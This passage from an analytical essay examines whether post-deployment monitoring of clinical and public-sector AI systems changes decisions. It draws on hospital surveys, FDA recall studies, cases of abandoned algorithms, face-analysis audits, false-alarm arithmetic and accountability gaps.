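The figures are much lower in public documents. Of 692 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023, only 62, or 9 per cent, had an approval summary that included a prospective study for surveillance after release. A manufacturer can monitor a device without putting the plan in a public summary, so the documents don't support the claim in some accounts that 9 per cent of AI health tools have a monitoring plan. The figure is also about manufacturers, so it doesn't conflict with 79 per cent of hospitals doing some checking of their own.

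Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system afterwards. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". That doesn't follow, because researchers often publish before long-term oversight has begun, and a hospital can track a model's errors automatically without a formal role for clinicians. The sample is also small. Even if 22 per cent of all deployments had formal clinician oversight, a random sample of 12 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

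There is also little published research on monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 studies that met its criteria. Only some followed a system in live use. Others tested updating methods, ran models silently or examined how ready hospitals were. The review left out vendors' documents and hospitals' internal reports, where most routine monitoring would appear, so it is better evidence about the research than about the practice.

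Hospitals also have little trial evidence to compare their own results with. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of 1,357 FDA-cleared devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. For nearly all the others, a hospital can check whether the device has become less accurate, but it has no trial result showing that the device helped patients in the first place.

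Judging from these sources, most large American hospitals probably check some of their models after introducing them. Continuous monitoring with preset limits is probably much rarer, but this is a guess because no survey here included a question about it.

### Why organisations abandon algorithms

If monitoring changes decisions, studies of abandoned systems should include cases where a withdrawal followed a measurement. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) examined 40 systems that had faced calls for abandonment or had been abandoned because of harm. The systems included chatbots, police software and welfare algorithms. The researchers searched three incident databases, consulted experts and built a timeline for each case from news articles, court documents and other public material.

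Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 products. That share can't be used to estimate how often organisations abandon such products, because the researchers chose cases for their variety and for the amount of public information about them. They also counted a product as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it. PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, therefore counts as abandoned, although dozens of US cities still had contracts with the company after others had cancelled theirs.

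In the timelines, someone typically discovers that a system exists or does harm, critics investigate it, the criticism spreads, and the owner responds and eventually makes a decision. Measurement happens mainly during the critics' investigation. In Missouri, for example, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change their care. Johnson and colleagues call such large audits highly effective. But their study identified themes in a set of cases and did not compare similar systems with and without an audit, so it can't show how much difference an audit makes.

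In other cases the press seems to have mattered more. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years on a tool for predicting child maltreatment. It decided to drop the tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, which had prompted a US senator to ask the department about racial bias. The timing suggests that publicity and politics influenced the decision. Measurement may still have been necessary, though not sufficient, because nobody can establish that a tool is biased without measuring its results.

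Courts were slower. An algorithm in Arkansas cut the hours of home care that disabled people received, and the state abandoned it about three years later, after a court had ruled against it. In a similar case in Idaho, lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement. In both states the people affected had noticed the harm themselves. The legal questions were about due process and administrative procedure, so a more accurate algorithm could have failed on the same grounds.

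Owners ended most of the abandoned systems by choice, and few explained why. Those who did usually cited harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and financial projections also played a part, which public sources would rarely show. Such sources also tend to miss the quiet replacements mentioned in the previous section, so the study is least likely to include the cases in which monitoring worked best.

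Consumer products were removed faster than systems that organisations use to make decisions about other people. A chatbot's users see its answers and can post them online, but someone whose benefits an algorithm has cut may not know the algorithm exists. Outsiders also struggle to test such systems, because they can't submit their own cases or obtain realistic data. Complaints are therefore a weak safeguard for these systems, and the organisation's own measurements matter more.

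Stopping a system also leaves its earlier decisions in place, and most owners in the study did not review them. To the researchers' knowledge, no employer re-read the CVs that an abandoned hiring tool had rejected. But British exam boards replaced all the grades that an algorithm had assigned, and the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family falsely accused of benefits fraud because of an algorithm. An organisation that has kept case-level records can at least find the people affected.

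### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls are less exposed to that selection, because researchers can start with a list of every authorised device. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8 per cent, and the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. (A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, and doesn't always take a product off the market.)

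| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled, but much of that gap disappears after adjusting for other differences between devices. For instance, software that comes with its own hardware had a recall rate of 12.1 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for software alone. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. Testing before release may reduce recalls, but this is modest evidence for it.

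Ren and colleagues also looked for reports of problems in the FDA's adverse-event database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources. This does not establish that reports lead to recalls, because safety notices themselves announce corrective action, so the comparison is partly between recalls and the notices announcing them. The analysis also records only whether a problem was ever reported, not whether the report came before the recall.

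Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in either source. Either something else prompted those recalls, quite possibly the manufacturer's own testing, or the search missed some reports because it relied on the names of devices and manufacturers. The manufacturers' stated reasons for those 22 recalls, if someone obtained them, would be some of the best evidence on whether internal monitoring leads to action.

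*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports recalls for 5.8 per cent of devices cleared up to July 2023 and adverse events for 5.2 per cent. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI, which could mean that AI devices are safer or that their failures are harder to see. A nurse notices when a pump breaks, but when a program misses a tumour, the scan looks like any other scan without a flag. The cancer may be found a year later without anyone connecting it to the software. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions how well the FDA's database captures problems with AI devices.

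Official surveillance isn't designed to find a gradual decline either. According to *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, it concentrates on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths, and the performance of radiology AI over time has mostly not been assessed systematically. By contrast, according to the same paper, trials of drugs after approval and data from routine care have revealed safety problems and led to withdrawals. So systematic measurement after release can get a product removed, at least in a field with shared data and a regulator that acts on them. We can't infer much about what monitoring could do from a recall rate of about 5 per cent in a field that has neither.

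### A repeated audit of face analysis

The face-analysis audits come closer to showing that measurement has an effect. Gender Shades, an outside audit, measured how accurate commercial systems were for people of different skin colour and gender, and named the companies in its published results. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit in 2019, the named companies' error rates had fallen. Johnson and colleagues add that many organisations referred to Gender Shades when they later suspended the sale or use of facial recognition.

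The improvement came after the audit and was in what the audit had measured, which is consistent with the audit having caused it. But a before-and-after comparison can't show how much the products would have improved anyway, or separate the effect of the measurement from that of the publicity. A company that found the same error rates in a private test would have had much less reason to hurry. The lesson is therefore limited for an organisation that monitors its own systems, because its results usually stay internal.

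### What a direct test would look like

None of these studies compares organisations that receive monitoring results with similar ones that don't, but a trial could. Researchers would monitor the same model at many hospitals and choose at random which hospitals get the reports at once and which get them a year later. Any result that suggested urgent danger would be reported immediately. The researchers would then count how many hospitals in each group repair, restrict or withdraw the model in that year. If 10 per cent would do so without reports and 30 per cent with them, a trial with about 62 hospitals in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

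That study would be large but not unreasonably so, since over a hundred healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in 2025. It would show how much monitoring is done for one model and whether it changes decisions. Finding out whether the changes helped patients would take far more data.

Other health systems, like UW Health, are dropping AI tools for reasons that accuracy tests would not reveal. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that they are doing so because patients ignored the tools or because Epic made them redundant. A hospital can detect the first problem by counting how many patients use a tool, which takes much less work than measuring its accuracy.

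### Goodhart's law and convenient measures

Participants in the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a major obstacle. In general form, the law says that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. This could easily happen at the invented hospital. If managers started to judge the team that runs the deterioration model by the model's sensitivity, the team could raise that figure by lowering the alert cut-off from about 15 to 5 per cent.

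| | Original cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations with an alert | 64 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alerts | 180 | 410 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.019 | −0.013 |

Sensitivity has risen by 26 points without any cheating or change to the model. But by the clinicians' own weighting of false alarms against missed cases, the alerts are now worse than having no alerts.

The hospital already reports false alerts alongside sensitivity, which exposes the trick in the table. This reporting wouldn't be enough if the team also narrowed the definition of a serious deterioration, because that could improve both figures at once. The hospital would be better protected if the people judged by a measure had no say in the definitions or the cut-off. It can also use the measure mainly to decide when to investigate, so that staff have less to gain from a good figure.

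The recall data suggest that the streetlight effect, mentioned earlier, matters here too. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports of problems with how people used them, 11 of software problems and 10 of wrong or unexpected output. Some devices had more than one kind of problem. A monitor that only compares outputs with outcomes could completely miss problems with how people use the system. This is a reason to spend part of the budget on watching people work with it, though I don't think it is an argument against measuring accuracy.

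### False alarms and cost

False alarms undermine a monitoring programme more when real faults are rare. Suppose the hospital runs 20 CUSUM charts, each as prone to false alarms as the one described earlier for the monthly number of deteriorations, and one real fault occurs each year. With the lower alarm threshold, h = 3, each chart gives a false alarm about every 10 years, so the 20 charts together give about two a year, and only about one alarm in three is real.

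With h = 5, the charts give a false alarm about once in four years, and roughly four alarms in five are real, but detection is slower. A hospital with a small team may still do better with these charts, because faster alarms don't help if staff don't believe them.

Workshop participants mentioned the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring" and said that some organisations may avoid it for that reason. Staff are part of the cost, and one participant warned that organisations without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". By one account, an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with people. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers of agents may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models so that they can still be monitored.

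Whether the cost is worth paying depends on what happens after an alarm. A rough formula for the yearly benefit is:

harm avoided = declines per year × months saved × harm per month × share of alarms that lead to a successful repair

Suppose the hospital's model loses five points of sensitivity once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. It then misses five more patients a month. Nurses prevent half of the deteriorations they are warned about, so 2.5 of those five could have been prevented. Monitoring detects the decline in six months, 18 months sooner than the two years staff would take to notice it themselves. If every alarm leads to a repair, monitoring prevents 0.2 × 18 × 2.5 = 9 deteriorations a year. A statistician who spends two days a month on it works 24 days a year, or under three days for each deterioration prevented, which seems clearly worthwhile.

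If only one alarm in three leads to a repair, the programme prevents three deteriorations a year, and each takes eight days of the statistician's time. If no alarm leads to a repair, it prevents none, and the hospital would do better to use that time elsewhere. These inputs are invented, but the number of deteriorations prevented is proportional to the share of alarms that lead to a repair, and the studies in this section give no figure for that share.

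### Who pays and who does the testing

The organisation that pays for monitoring often isn't the one that benefits. Patients benefit when a hospital discovers that a model's performance has declined, but the hospital has to pay to fix it and may be sued. Vendors have even less reason to monitor. Workshop participants said that customers have no incentive to pay extra for monitoring features, and complained that developers lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people. Lunde lists misaligned financial incentives among the reasons so few medical devices are rigorously evaluated.

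In the Arkansas case, the state had to pay $460,000 to three people whose care the algorithm had cut, and the organisation that had developed the algorithm paid none of it. Johnson and colleagues recommend making vendors liable too, which would give them a reason to find faults early. But liability could also discourage vendors from looking for faults, as could the EU AI Act's duty to correct them.

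A related worry is that the people who run the tests profit from good results. One participant asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Independent testing could help, and the face-analysis audits show that it can work when outsiders can buy access to a product. It is much harder for a welfare algorithm or a hospital model, because outsiders have neither the system nor the data. A realistic compromise in those cases is for the organisation to collect the data and someone else to analyse them, with the power to ask for more. The organisation could still record outcomes dishonestly, but it would lose easier ways to make the results look good, such as choosing the metric after seeing them.

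### When nobody knows what to do with an alarm

One workshop participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Of all the complaints, this is the most relevant to whether monitoring changes decisions, because an organisation can have a good metric, a solid baseline and a statistically valid alarm, yet send the result to a committee that has never discussed how to respond.

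Making several groups accountable doesn't solve this. In the hospital survey, 74 per cent of hospitals said several groups or officials were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. The models may get a thorough review as a result, or each group may expect another to act. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, argues that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is often unclear or exists only on paper, and calls this an "accountability vacuum".

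El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was more "actionable" when it came with a way to correct problems and an institution ready to use it. They drew this theme from 18 very different studies and caution against treating their findings as tested standards. The theme is still plausible, and an organisation can easily check whether it has both. The hospital could run a drill in which it tells the duty manager that sensitivity has dropped to 44 per cent. If nobody has decided three days later whether to keep the alerts on, the hospital has found a problem that more measurement would not fix.
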